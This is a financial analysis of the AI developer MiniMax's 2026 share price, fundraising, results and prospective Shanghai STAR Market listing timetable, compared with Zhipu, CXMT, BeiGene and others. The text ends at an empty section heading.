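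After listing, an unprofitable company goes into the growth tier, which visibly separates it from profitable companies. It leaves the tier once it meets the profit conditions, and the first companies had left by June 2026, according to China Securities Journal. Individuals need at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience to buy STAR Market shares directly. They must also sign a separate risk statement before buying shares in newly listed growth-tier companies.

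Small savers can still invest indirectly despite these limits, because anyone can buy a fund that holds the shares. The same newspaper reported that funds focused on the STAR Market managed more than 390 billion yuan at the end of May 2026. If MiniMax joined the main STAR Market indices, funds that track them would have to buy its shares whatever the price.

So far the exchange has used the fifth standard sparingly. By July 2026 it had admitted 24 companies under it, only four more than a year earlier, and 63 of the STAR Market's 611 companies had listed without a profit. China Securities Journal generally praised the reforms but said that how to assess a new company's technology and commercial prospects was still an unsolved problem. An application from MiniMax would require the exchange to make that assessment.

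## Share price, losses and new money from June to December 2026

MiniMax's share price fell by about 90% in the six months after the Shanghai filing, then doubled in eight trading days. During the same period, the company raised about HK$16 billion in Hong Kong, almost three times what it raised in its January offering. Its operating losses more than doubled.

The table gives the price on the main dates. Each market value is the price multiplied by the number of shares in issue at the time.

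| Date in 2026 | Price (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 840 | 263 | Tutoring filing |
| 1 June | 708 | 222 | First trading day after the Shanghai announcement; M3 released |
| 2 June | about 667 | 209 | |
| 8 July | 362.60 | 114 | Last day of the main lock-up |
| 9 July | 297.40 | 93 | Early investors free to sell |
| 27 August | 314 (midday) | 110 | First-half results |
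| 20 October | 168.30 (day's low) | 59 | Day after the release of M3.1 Flash |
| 22 October | 159.10 (day's low) | 56 | First fall below the HK$165 offering price |
| 25 November | 87.40 | 31 | Record-low close |
| 4 December | about 156 | 55 | Day after the release of M4 |
| 7 December | 175.20 (midday) | 62 | |

### Why the shares fell in June

MiniMax's shares fell almost 16% on Monday, 1 June, after the company announced its Shanghai plan the previous evening. DoNews reported that the shares opened higher and fell later in the day, which suggests that the plan itself didn't cause the fall. If investors had disliked the plan, for example because they feared dilution, as they usually do when a company plans to issue shares, the price should have dropped at the opening.

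The size of the fall is also evidence against dilution as the cause. New shares reduce existing holders' fraction of the company but bring in cash, so the holders lose only if the company sells the shares too cheaply. MiniMax lost about HK$41 billion of market value that day. Even if investors expected it to raise as much as Zhipu's 15 billion yuan (about HK$17 billion), the loss was more than twice that amount.

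Zhipu's share price also shows that a Shanghai plan was not enough to put investors off a Chinese model developer. Zhipu had started pre-listing tutoring at the end of April, according to Yicai, and its board approved the Shanghai offering on the same day that MiniMax's shares fell. Yet Zhipu's shares reached a record HK$2,980 on 22 June, 东方财富网 reported. Some investors may have preferred Zhipu because its plan was more definite, but there is no direct evidence that they sold MiniMax to buy it.

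Profit-taking probably played some part. At HK$840 the shares cost five times the offering price, so people who had bought in January had large gains to protect. But most early backers were still under lock-up, and anyone who had bought near the March peak was already losing money. That left fairly few holders who could take profits, though so few shares were trading that even they could move the price.

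MiniMax also released its M3 model on 1 June. The Securities Times, in *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, dates the start of the share price's rapid decline to that release. A week later MiniMax halved the model's price. Fioretti, Sebastian and Stephens, in *MiniMax joins China AI fundraising rush with US$2 bil deal*, reported that the cut made investors doubt the company's pricing power, and attributed the fall in the share price since March mainly to growing concern about how competitive its models were.

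The price cut came too late to explain the first two days of the fall, but it helps explain why the shares lost almost half their remaining value between 2 June and 8 July. Weak confidence in the models fits that longer decline better than the Shanghai plan does. The two pieces of news reached the market so close together that nobody can reliably separate their effects on the shares on 1 June.

### The end of the lock-up

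On 9 July the six-month lock-up on early investors ended, and the shares fell 18% to HK$297.40. Estimates of how many shares became free to sell vary. *解禁时刻开启，但MiniMax还没到“验牌”时刻*, a commentary on TMTPost's Chinese site, cites an estimate by the investment bank CICC of about 146 million, or 63% of the Class A shares. Another estimate was 107 million, or about 34% of all the company's shares. Even the lower estimate was more than three times the number of shares MiniMax sold in its Hong Kong offering.

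Several groups of shareholders, including cornerstone investors, state-backed funds and the founders, had said beforehand that they would keep their shares. According to the commentary, such statements may not be legally binding, and venture funds eventually have to sell. When the lock-up ended at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, two shareholders announced plans to sell within two days.

Trading on 9 July suggests that most of MiniMax's holders waited to sell. The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds* put the day's turnover at HK$6.84 billion. That was only about 20 million shares at the day's prices, some of which probably changed hands more than once. The possibility of later sales may have affected the price more than the actual sales did.

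More shares were due to become tradable after that. The commentary expected a second release, of about 12%, between late August and early October.

In the first week of July, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Citi all recommended buying the shares, with target prices of HK$860, HK$500 and HK$533. By early December the price was about a third of the lowest target.

### The July placing and convertible bonds

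Before trading opened on 10 July, one day after the lock-up ended, MiniMax agreed to sell 35.6 million new Class A shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. The shares went to selected investors at HK$268 each, 9.89% below the previous close, according to 东方财富网's *MINIMAX：拟配售3560万股新A类股份* (2026). Buyers in this kind of sale, called a placing, normally expect a discount because they take a large block at short notice. The market price fell as much as 9.8% during the day, almost to the placing price.

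The deal did not need a shareholder vote because shareholders had already given the board a general mandate, a standing permission to issue a limited number of shares. Morgan Stanley and UBS arranged both sales, and the company had the money within a week. The placing closed on 14 July and the bond issue on 16 July, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026). After costs, the placing raised HK$9.44 billion and the bond issue HK$6.43 billion, about $2.0 billion in total.

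Other Chinese technology companies were raising money at the same time. Fioretti and colleagues reported that Zhipu had sold $4 billion of shares that week, twice as much as MiniMax raised from shares and bonds together.

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. A subsidiary, MiniMax Innovations Limited, issued these bonds and MiniMax guarantees them, according to Maples Group, whose law firm advised the company. The bonds have a zero coupon, meaning they pay no regular interest. Investors accept this because they can profit if the shares rise and can ask for their money back if the shares don't.

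MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026) states that the bonds convert into about 19,402,985 shares. Dividing the amount borrowed by that number gives the price per share at conversion:

HK$6,500,000,000 ÷ 19,402,985 = HK$335

This price is 25% above the placing price and 12.6% above the close on 9 July. Those premiums overstate how ambitious it was, because the shares had closed at an average of HK$333.08 over the previous five trading days.

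An investor with HK$1 million of bonds can convert them into about 2,985 shares. At a share price of HK$400, they would be worth HK$1.19 million, so converting would make sense. At the 7 December price of HK$175.20, they would be worth about HK$523,000, and the investor would do better to wait for repayment. MiniMax's October return shows that nobody had converted any bonds by the end of that month.

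If the shares stay below HK$335, MiniMax will probably have to repay the full HK$6.5 billion, about $830 million, in 2027. The Standard, citing a Bloomberg report on the sales documents, gave a repayment price of 102.75% of the amount borrowed, which would raise the total to HK$6.68 billion. It also mentioned a 2.75% coupon, which contradicts the company's announcement. Most likely, investors receive their 2.75% as a single payment when the bonds mature. In that case the bonds probably run for about a year and would fall due around July 2027.

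The shares would have to rise 91% from their 7 December price to reach HK$335. MiniMax could borrow again to repay the bonds, but new lenders would probably want better terms if the share price were still low. Converting the bonds into shares would avoid repaying them in cash but add 19.4 million shares, about 5% of the total after conversion.

MiniMax plans to spend the new money on computing infrastructure, model research, developing and selling its Harness product worldwide, working capital and general purposes. In AI, a harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. These purposes cover nearly everything the company does. In August, another company, Envision Greenwise (2026), announced that a MiniMax affiliate would take part in Envision's HK$1.1 billion fundraising for an AI cloud business.

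The placing increased the number of shares by 11.4% and reduced Yan's holding from 25.2% to 22.7%. In September MiniMax issued another 3,244,875 shares under its staff share plan, according to its return for that month. These two issues account for the whole rise from 313.6 million shares in April to 352.5 million at the end of October. Someone who owned 1% of the company in April and bought no more shares would have owned 0.89% by the end of October.

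### The first-half results

MiniMax earned $117 million of revenue in the first six months of 2026, nearly 50% more than in all of 2025. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. MiniMax published the revenue shares for 2025, but the other 2025 figures are approximate because they are calculated from its growth rates.

| US$ million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
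| Revenue | 30 | 117 |
| of which consumer apps | 21 | 43 |
| of which platform and other business services | 9 | 74 |
| Reported net loss | 402 | 358 |
| Adjusted net loss | 139 | 293 |

Business customers drove most of the growth. Revenue from the Open Platform and other business services rose about eightfold to $73.9 million, or 63.4% of the total, while revenue from the apps roughly doubled. MiniMax had earned two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from consumers, but it now depended mainly on selling access to its models. This made it more exposed to price competition, because developers can often switch easily to a cheaper model.

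The gross margin fell to 17.9%, from 25.4% in 2025. As a result, MiniMax's gross profit of about $21 million was barely higher than in all of 2025, when sales were much lower. The price cut on M3 came too late in the half to explain the whole fall in margin.

Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) reported that the net loss fell 11% to $358 million. That makes the half look better than it was, because the earlier loss included large revaluations of the preferred shares. Without such items, the adjusted loss rose 111% to $293 million, more than in the whole of 2025. But it grew more slowly than revenue, so MiniMax lost about $2.50 for every dollar of sales, compared with $3.20 in 2025.

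Management's figures for recurring revenue were more encouraging. Yun Yeyi said in late May that it had more than doubled in two months. By August it had reached $800 million on an annual basis, according to a headline listed in *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026), a story from the business news publisher Caixin (财新网). That is about $67 million a month, more than three times the first-half average. But customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time.

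### How long the cash would last

Published figures allow a rough estimate of MiniMax's cash after the July fundraising. In 2025 its operations used $280 million of cash, about 12% more than its adjusted loss. At the same ratio, they would have used about $330 million in the first half of 2026.

| | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash, deposits and short-term investments at the end of 2025 | 1.05 |
| Hong Kong offering, before costs | +0.71 |
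| Estimated cash used by operations, January to June 2026 | −0.33 |
| July placing and bonds, after costs | +2.03 |
| **Estimated total in mid-July 2026** | **about 3.5** |

At the first-half rate of cash use, about $660 million a year, this would last a little over five years. Repaying the bonds in cash would shorten that to about four years, or until the middle of 2030. But the adjusted loss had doubled in a year. If cash use doubled from the first-half rate and the company also repaid the bonds, the money would run out around the middle of 2028. These estimates exclude equipment purchases, which could be large if MiniMax builds its own infrastructure.

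Higher revenue would reduce MiniMax's losses only modestly while margins stay low. At a gross margin of 17.9%, yearly revenue of $800 million would leave about $143 million after direct costs. That is about $100 million more than the annualized first-half figure, while the adjusted loss is running at nearly $600 million a year. MiniMax needs more customers and either better margins or slower growth in research spending. It is not about to run out of money, however, and the July deal gave it time to wait for the Shanghai listing.

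### Cheaper models and a new low

The price held up for a while after the fundraising. On 6 August the shares joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares through mainland brokers, and rose as much as 22.8% during the day. They were at HK$314, still well above the placing price, when MiniMax published its results three weeks later.

MiniMax's shares had fallen to about HK$185 by mid-October. On the evening of 19 October, after more than four months without a new text model, MiniMax released M3.1 Flash. The company charges customers 1 yuan per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) they send and 4 yuan per million the model generates. Caixin reported that M3 had cost 2.1 and 8.4 yuan for ordinary requests and twice as much for very long ones. MiniMax said customers would save 70% overall. DeepSeek released a model on the same day and described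 it as the best value available.

MiniMax's shares rose on 20 October, then fell to HK$168.30, the lowest price since the listing. Two days later they dropped below the offering price, erasing every gain since January. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) attributed the fall to stronger competition, high costs and slow progress in making money from the models. Chinese rivals kept releasing cheaper models, OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut their prices sharply, and MiniMax's new model had failed to impress investors.

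Some of the fall was sector-wide. According to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026), Hong Kong technology shares were falling generally, and Zhipu dropped to HK$447 that day, 85% below its June peak, while MiniMax was 88% below its own peak. The similar losses suggest that investors were revaluing Chinese model developers as a group, though MiniMax's decline had started three months before Zhipu's.

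### The export registration

On 23 October MiniMax announced that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models with China's Ministry of Commerce, according to 东方财富网's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology had jointly introduced the registration requirement in Announcement No. 48 of 2026. It applies when a company publishes a model for anyone to download or licenses it to customers abroad.

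MiniMax earned about 60% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China, so a problem with export clearance could have hurt it badly. The registration should also help MiniMax meet the export condition in the Shanghai exchange's AI guideline, but only for the models it covers. MiniMax will presumably have to register later models too.

### November's low and the December recovery

The shares fell much further in November, losing 20.5% over the three trading days to 18 November, although mainland investors bought a net HK$596 million of shares through Stock Connect. 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026) reported that they reached another low on 23 November and traded at HK$97.40. Two days later they fell 13.8% to close at HK$87.40, 93% below the March peak and 47% below the offering price. The article on the Securities Times site attributed the long decline to the lock-up releases, wider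 losses, competition and a shortage of computing power.

At that price MiniMax was worth about 26.5 billion yuan. A further fall of about 25% would have taken it below the 20 billion yuan minimum for red chips listed abroad.

The share price began to recover before MiniMax announced a new model. On 27 November its shares and Zhipu's both rose more than 20% during the day. Caixin reported the same day that Apple had removed a MiniMax chat app from its store over "pornographic content". The removal doesn't seem to have stopped the rally, but the Shanghai exchange may ask about it, since the exchange's AI guideline also covers compliance with content rules.

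On the evening of 3 December MiniMax released M4, its largest model so far. M4 came first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 tests by the company's own measurements, but 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) noted that it still trailed the best closed models from abroad. MiniMax has adapted M4 to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, which should make the company less dependent on scarce foreign hardware. In China M4 costs 5 yuan per million tokens sent and 20 yuan per million generated, five times the price of M3.1 Flash. If customers accept that price, M4 could improve the company's gross margin.

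MiniMax's shares had already risen by nearly a fifth on the afternoon before it released M4. On 4 December they rose by almost half to HK$195.80, according to now財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026), but closed at about HK$156. Zhipu's shares also jumped that morning but lost their whole gain, so M4 probably explains much of the gain that MiniMax kept.

*大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊万, 2026) reported that the shares stood at HK$175.20 at midday on 7 December, up more than 12% on the day. MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index that day, so buying by index-tracking funds may have added to demand. The company was worth HK$61.8 billion, or about 53 billion yuan, close to its value in mid-October. The share price was slightly above what investors paid in January but 35% below what buyers paid in the July placing.

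## The steps after tutoring and how long they may take

Judging by how long other companies took, MiniMax is unlikely to start trading in Shanghai before September 2027, and January 2028 is more realistic. The rules limit a review to about six months from the day the Shanghai Stock Exchange (SSE) accepts an application, but many kinds of delay don't count toward that limit. The wait between tutoring and an application is even harder to predict. Zhipu had finished tutoring by early July 2026 and still had no mainland shares at the end of November.

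### From tutoring to the first day of trading

The table lists the remaining steps in their usual order, with the legal time limit for each.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring acceptance | The CSRC's Shanghai office | 20 working days |
| Approval of the offering | MiniMax's board and shareholders | None, though a special shareholder meeting normally needs 14 days' notice |
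| Application | CITIC, as sponsor | Within 12 months of tutoring acceptance |
| Decision to accept the application for review | SSE | 5 working days; the company gets up to 30 more to supply missing papers |
| First written questions | SSE | 20 working days after accepting the application |
| Replies | MiniMax and its advisers | Three months in total |
| Further questions | SSE | 10 working days after each reply |
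| Listing committee hearing | SSE | No separate limit; the committee can postpone its decision once, for up to two months |
| Registration | CSRC | 20 working days |
| Pricing and first day of trading | MiniMax and CITIC | The company must issue the shares within a year of registration |

The SSE and the CSRC together have at most three months from the day the exchange accepts the application, not counting the company's three months for replies. The six-month figure is the sum of these two limits.

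MiniMax's board has so far agreed only to explore a Shanghai listing. Before CITIC can apply, the board has to approve a plan, including how many shares to sell, how to price them and how to spend the proceeds. Shareholders then vote on it. Yan can pass an ordinary resolution alone, but changing the company's constitution requires three-quarters of the votes cast, so Yan would need other shareholders' support. These votes can take place before or after tutoring acceptance, so they need not add time.

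CITIC then submits the application. The exchange's 2024 rules on STAR Market applications require the company to assess whether it suits the board, and the sponsor to check that assessment and reach its own professional judgement. *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* (可, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the SSE consulted on revising those rules to support more fields, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. The change should make little difference to MiniMax, because AI was already a supported field.

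The exchange publishes the draft prospectus when it accepts an application, and later publishes its questions and the company's answers. Investors would learn far more about MiniMax's plan from these documents than they have from CITIC's progress reports.

After the questions, the listing committee, a panel that includes outside experts, reviews the case and can question the company's representatives. If the exchange is satisfied, it sends its opinion and the file to the CSRC; otherwise, it ends the review. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's 2024 consultation draft of its review rules, *上海证券交易所股票发行上市审核规则（征求意见稿）*, applies the same procedure to red-chip companies, so MiniMax's Cayman registration doesn't give it a shorter route.

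The CSRC relies mainly on the exchange's work, but it can ask the exchange to put more questions or send the case back for further review. Its 2023 draft registration measures also make it responsible for coordinating the exchanges' standards and regularly checking how they apply them.

Once the CSRC registers the offering, MiniMax can sell the shares at any time in the following year. CITIC would normally collect bids from institutional investors, agree a price with the company and then take orders from the public. New STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days. The memory-chip maker CXMT sold its shares at 8.66 yuan, and they opened at 49.50 yuan on 27 July 2026, according to *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable* (Liu, 2026).

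### What stops the clock

The three-month limit on the regulators covers only the time they spend on an ordinary review. It excludes the company's replies, on-site inspections, special checks that the exchange orders from the sponsor, and any postponement by the listing committee. It also excludes time spent consulting other authorities or handling events after the hearing. A review can therefore last a year without the regulators exceeding their limit.

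The exchange can also suspend a review, for example if the authorities start investigating the sponsor or if the company's accounts go out of date. The company normally has three months to solve the problem, or the exchange ends the review.

The audited figures in a prospectus are valid for six months after the end of the period they cover, and a company can ask for up to three more months in special circumstances. Accounts to 31 December 2026 would be valid until 30 June 2027, or until 30 September with the longest extension. If the review continued past that date, MiniMax would have to add audited figures for a later period, and the exchange could ask about any changes in them.

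This matters more to MiniMax than to a company with steady results, because its margin and revenue both changed sharply in the first half of 2026. New accounts could strengthen or weaken the case for listing it.

The validity rule also affects when companies apply. The exchange accepted applications from Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics and AI chips, on 30 June 2025 and from CXMT on 30 December 2025, each at the end of a six-month validity period. MiniMax published its 2025 results in March. If it follows the same schedule next year, the natural time to apply with full-year 2026 accounts would be between late March and the end of June 2027. It could apply sooner by paying for an audit of part of 2026.

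### The confidential preliminary review

Since July 2025, technology companies have been able to ask the SSE for a preliminary review of their documents before they apply, if disclosing their business, technology or listing plans too early could seriously harm them. The exchange asks questions much as it would in a formal review, but publishes nothing at this stage. The company must still formally apply afterwards, and the earlier questions and answers then become public.

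A favourable preliminary review does not bind the exchange. It can shorten the public stage because the staff already know the company, which has answered many of their questions. The total time may not be much shorter, since some of the work has moved to before the application. CXMT used this route and still took almost seven months from its formal application to its first day of trading.

MiniMax has some reasons to seek a confidential review. Competitors could learn from its published answers what it pays for computing power, how much each model earns and which customers matter most. A long public review could also unsettle its Hong Kong share price. But MiniMax has to announce price-sensitive information in Hong Kong, so keeping its plans confidential could be harder than for a private company. It would also have to convince the exchange that disclosure would do real harm, even though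 it already sells its models openly and publishes accounts.

Because the process is confidential, companies, including Zhipu, may have taken further steps since tutoring even if no application is public.

### What the exchange would probably ask

MiniMax could face questions similar to those the SSE asked Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI chips. Enflame was also losing money when it applied to the STAR Market, and CITIC Securities was its sponsor too. The SSE sent its first questions on 11 February 2026. Enflame's reply, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), runs to more than 200 pages and covers 14 topics, including competition, core technology, losses, dealings with related parties, revenue, customers, suppliers, profit margins, control of the company and the use of the proceeds.

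Enflame depended heavily on Tencent, the Chinese internet group, so the exchange asked whether Enflame's chips suited Tencent so closely that the company would struggle to win other customers. Enflame replied that one potential customer had placed a small test order and that it was negotiating terms for larger orders with another, but it did not name either.

The exchange also asked Enflame about its 2023 write-down of about 126 million yuan on unsold second-generation chips. Enflame explained that demand had shifted to large AI models, which the older chips handled poorly. The exchange could similarly ask MiniMax how long a model earns money before competitors overtake it, since the company halved M3's price a week after releasing it.

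MiniMax would have to explain when it expects to make a profit and what has to happen first. Its answer would depend on assumptions about prices, computing costs and research spending that the exchange can test against the company's recent results. Sales of M4 will be important evidence because they will show whether customers pay more for a better model.

CITIC would have to show that MiniMax's overseas sales were real, which is harder when customers are spread across many countries and many are individuals paying small amounts. It can compare the company's usage records with payments from app stores and banks, but it can interview only a fraction of the users. In its notes on the 2024 draft review rules, the exchange called for sponsors to check bank records, customers and suppliers more rigorously.

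The exchange would probably ask what led to CITIC's criticism in October, what MiniMax had changed since and how long the new controls had been working. It might also ask how independent directors can restrain Yan, who runs the company and controls most of the votes. MiniMax would need to show that it pays a fair price for cloud services from Alibaba, a shareholder that competes with it in AI models.

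The most obvious dispute is the Hollywood studios' copyright case. The exchange would probably ask MiniMax's lawyers to estimate what a defeat could cost and whether the company could keep selling Hailuo AI afterwards. MiniMax could list before the case ends, but the case would be a more serious obstacle if it threatened technology or income that the company can't do without.

After raising so much in Hong Kong in July, MiniMax would have to explain why it needs to raise more in Shanghai. Large purchases of computing equipment might be the easiest to justify, because the company can specify their price and date.

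Enflame took 64 days to answer the exchange's first set of questions, about two-thirds of the three months a company has for all its replies. MiniMax might need as long because of its foreign customers, its two share classes and the American lawsuit. It can save time by preparing answers during tutoring, since most of these questions are predictable.

### How long other companies took

Six cases show how much actual review times differ from the legal limits. Four involve recent Chinese technology companies. The other two involve SMIC and BeiGene, which were Cayman companies with shares already trading abroad.

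| Company | Main dates | Time from acceptance of the application |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, memory chips | Accepted 30 December 2025; listed 27 July 2026 | 209 days to listing |
| Unitree, robots | Accepted 20 March 2026; committee approval 1 June; sent to the CSRC 2 June; registered by 6 July | 108 days to registration |
| Moore Threads, AI and graphics chips | Accepted 30 June 2025; committee approval 26 September; registered 30 October; listed 5 December | 158 days to listing |
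| Enflame, AI chips | Accepted 22 January 2026; first questions 11 February; reply 16 April | 84 days to first reply |
| SMIC, contract chipmaker | Accepted 1 June 2020; committee approval 19 June; registered 29 June; listed 16 July | 45 days to listing |
| BeiGene, cancer drugs | Accepted 29 January 2021; committee approval 28 June; registered 16 November; listed 15 December | 320 days to listing |

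SMIC's speed shows that being an offshore company does not in itself cause a delay. But SMIC was profitable, and the authorities had strong reasons to hurry because it was nationally important and applied during a dispute with the United States over access to chip technology. MiniMax makes large losses and is a much less important supplier to Chinese industry.

BeiGene is the better comparison for an unprofitable Cayman company. Its application took five months to reach committee approval and almost five more to obtain registration. The second wait was far longer than the 20-working-day limit, which shows that registration can take much longer when the CSRC has further questions or the company has to update its documents. Drug companies face different questions, so BeiGene's timetable is only a rough guide for an AI developer.

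Unitree, which planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan according to RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026), moved faster. The committee approved its application about ten weeks after the exchange accepted it. The exchange sent the case to the CSRC the next day, according to a headline on the page of 第一财经's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”* (2026). By 6 July, about five weeks later, the registration had taken effect. Unitree was profitable, and the preliminary review had probably dealt with some questions in advance.

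Moore Threads may be the most useful case for an optimistic estimate. Like MiniMax, it was an AI company with large losses and CITIC Securities as its sponsor. It took 88 days to reach committee approval, 34 more to register and 36 more to start trading. SMIC took 17 days to go from registration to trading, and BeiGene took 29. MiniMax should allow three to five weeks for this step, unless it chooses to wait for a better price.

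Every company in the table reached the application stage, and five won committee approval or listed. The table omits companies that gave up during tutoring or withdrew later, so it makes the process look more reliable than it is.

Market conditions can also affect the timetable. Mainland offerings raised $6.7 billion by 22 May 2026, 76% more than in the same period of 2025, RTHK reported. Then CXMT's offering, worth up to 66.6 billion yuan, led to fears that it would draw money from other technology shares. Liu reported that the CSRC held a series of meetings with companies, brokers, fund managers and academics and promised to respond to those concerns.

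If MiniMax sold new shares equal to 8% of the enlarged company at its 7 December price, it would raise about 4.6 billion yuan, or 7% of the maximum CXMT could raise. An offering of that size is unlikely to strain the market, but MiniMax would still have to wait if the authorities slowed all new listings to support share prices.

### Zhipu's unfinished Shanghai listing

Zhipu is the closest comparison for the period before a company applies to list, and it has been trying to list on the mainland longer than MiniMax has.

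Zhipu first filed for tutoring with the CSRC's Beijing office in April 2025, with CICC as its investment bank, before it was listed anywhere. It then changed its plan and listed first in Hong Kong, raising about HK$4.3 billion in January 2026. In February it withdrew the first tutoring filing and made a new one, adding Guotai Haitong Securities as a second bank, according to Tiger Brokers' *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances*. Yicai's late-April start date for Zhipu's tutoring probably refers to the first filing.

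On 1 June 2026 Zhipu's board approved a plan to issue A-shares. According to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), Zhipu planned to use 12 billion yuan for general-purpose models, 2 billion for the platform through which customers use them, and 1 billion for working capital. It planned to issue 9.1 million to 38.8 million new shares, which would make up 2% to 8% of the company, within 12 months of receiving the CSRC's registration.

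The CSRC's website showed Zhipu at the tutoring acceptance stage on 17 June, the day the SSE issued its AI guideline. Zhipu's shareholders approved the offering at the annual meeting on 22 June, only about four months after the new tutoring filing. The Hong Kong shares reached their record price the same day.

Reports then appeared that Zhipu had withdrawn its A-share tutoring filing. 可 (2026), in *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*, reported that on 7 July the company called them seriously untrue and suggested that someone was spreading them to move the share price. Citing the CSRC's website, it said that tutoring was complete. The rumour may have come from a misreading of the regulator's records, since Zhipu had withdrawn its first filing in February. 魏 (2026), in *撤回A股上市辅导备案？*, reported that the company promised to announce any major developments. Zhipu did not say when it would apply.

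Two days later, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares in Hong Kong at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close, to raise HK$31.4 billion, according to Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 9% that morning.

Zhipu has also issued 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds due in 2027. They appear in Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), the company's monthly return under its new English name. The return lists 263 million H-shares, 225 million unlisted shares and no A-shares at 30 November.

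There is no sign that Zhipu had filed a public application with the SSE by early December, five months after it said tutoring was complete. It has not publicly explained the wait.

The July share sale and the bonds were together worth about 47 billion yuan, more than three times what Zhipu wanted to raise in Shanghai, so it could wait. But the bonds convert into shares at HK$892.50, about twice the share price on 22 October. If the shares don't recover, Zhipu may have to repay the bonds in cash in 2027, which could lead it to return to the Shanghai plan.

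The falling share price made the original plan harder. At the Hong Kong price on 17 June, Zhipu could have raised 15 billion yuan by selling about 10 million shares. At the 22 October price of HK$447, it would have needed to sell about 39 million, slightly more than its shareholders had approved. Mainland investors might pay more than the Hong Kong price, but the company could not count on that.

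The age of Zhipu's accounts may also have affected the timing. Its 2025 figures were valid until 30 June unless it obtained an extension, and shareholders approved the plan only eight days before that date. If Zhipu missed it, the company would probably have needed audited figures for the first half of 2026, which take time to prepare. Zhipu may also have entered the confidential preliminary review, in which case outsiders would not see any progress.

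None of these explanations suggests that the exchange has rejected Zhipu. But the company completed tutoring acceptance between 17 June and 7 July 2026, and it must apply within a year of completion or go through tutoring again. If Zhipu applies before then, its questions and answers will be a much better guide for MiniMax than Enflame's. They could also help ModelBest, a Beijing company that makes smaller models for cars and phones. ModelBest filed for tutoring in August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026).

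### An estimate for MiniMax

The estimate below starts from three assumed dates for MiniMax's application and adds the time that three other companies took to list after their applications were accepted.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring acceptance finished | Late February 2027 | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| SSE accepts the application | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
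| Accounts in the application | Full year 2026 | Full year 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Time to listing | 158 days, as for Moore Threads | 209 days, as for CXMT | 320 days, as for BeiGene |
| **Estimated first day of trading** | **Early September 2027** | **Late January 2028** | **Mid-November 2028** |

The early date, mid-May 2027, leaves little room for delay. CITIC would have to request tutoring acceptance in mid-January, when its next progress report is due, and the Shanghai office would have to finish within its 20 working days. MiniMax would also need to settle its spending plan, hold its board and shareholder votes and publish audited 2026 results by the second half of March. The review would then have to go as fast as SMIC's. The rules allow this schedule, but it is very unlikely for a company with MiniMax's losses and legal disputes.

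The middle date gives MiniMax a few more months to improve its controls and prepare the application. It assumes that the company applies just before its 2026 accounts expire, as Moore Threads and CXMT did with their own accounts. CXMT's 209 days exclude its preliminary review, so MiniMax could take longer if it is less prepared when it applies. But its offering would be far smaller than CXMT's and should be easier for the market to absorb.

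The late date assumes that MiniMax hesitates as Zhipu has done and then goes through a review as slow as BeiGene's. The listing could come later or not happen at all, since MiniMax could wait longer for its share price to recover, fail the review or drop the plan. It hasn't committed to a date in any of its announcements.

Even the early date probably comes after MiniMax's convertible bonds fall due, so the company cannot count on money from Shanghai to repay them.

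CITIC's January report will be the first chance to check the estimate. If CITIC requests tutoring acceptance around then, the early date of September 2027 will remain possible. If it plans another full quarter of tutoring instead, acceptance would be very unlikely to finish before May, and the early date would move to about the end of 2027.

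## What listing in both cities would give MiniMax, and what it would cost

A Shanghai listing could help MiniMax most by getting it a higher price for new shares, because mainland investors usually pay more than Hong Kong investors for a stake in the same company. The other benefits are smaller because MiniMax can already raise money in Hong Kong within days, and many mainland investors can already buy its shares there. The biggest drawback is dilution. If MiniMax raised 15 billion yuan at its mid-October share price, the new shareholders would own about a fifth of the company.

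MiniMax has said little about its reasons. Yicai reported that it wanted to maximize its valuation, its flexibility in raising money and the reach of its brand. It is one of many Hong Kong-listed companies making the same move. 东方财富网's *港股公司加快“回A”步伐 硬科技资产青睐“H+A”模式* (2026) reported that Lygend Resources, a nickel producer, completed its return to the mainland market on 30 September, and that at least seven others were preparing to follow. 第一财经's *港股“北归”风起，分析称科技企业“先H后A”具备多重优势* (2026) attributed the trend to official support for dual listings and to companies' continuing need for money.

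### A second place to raise money

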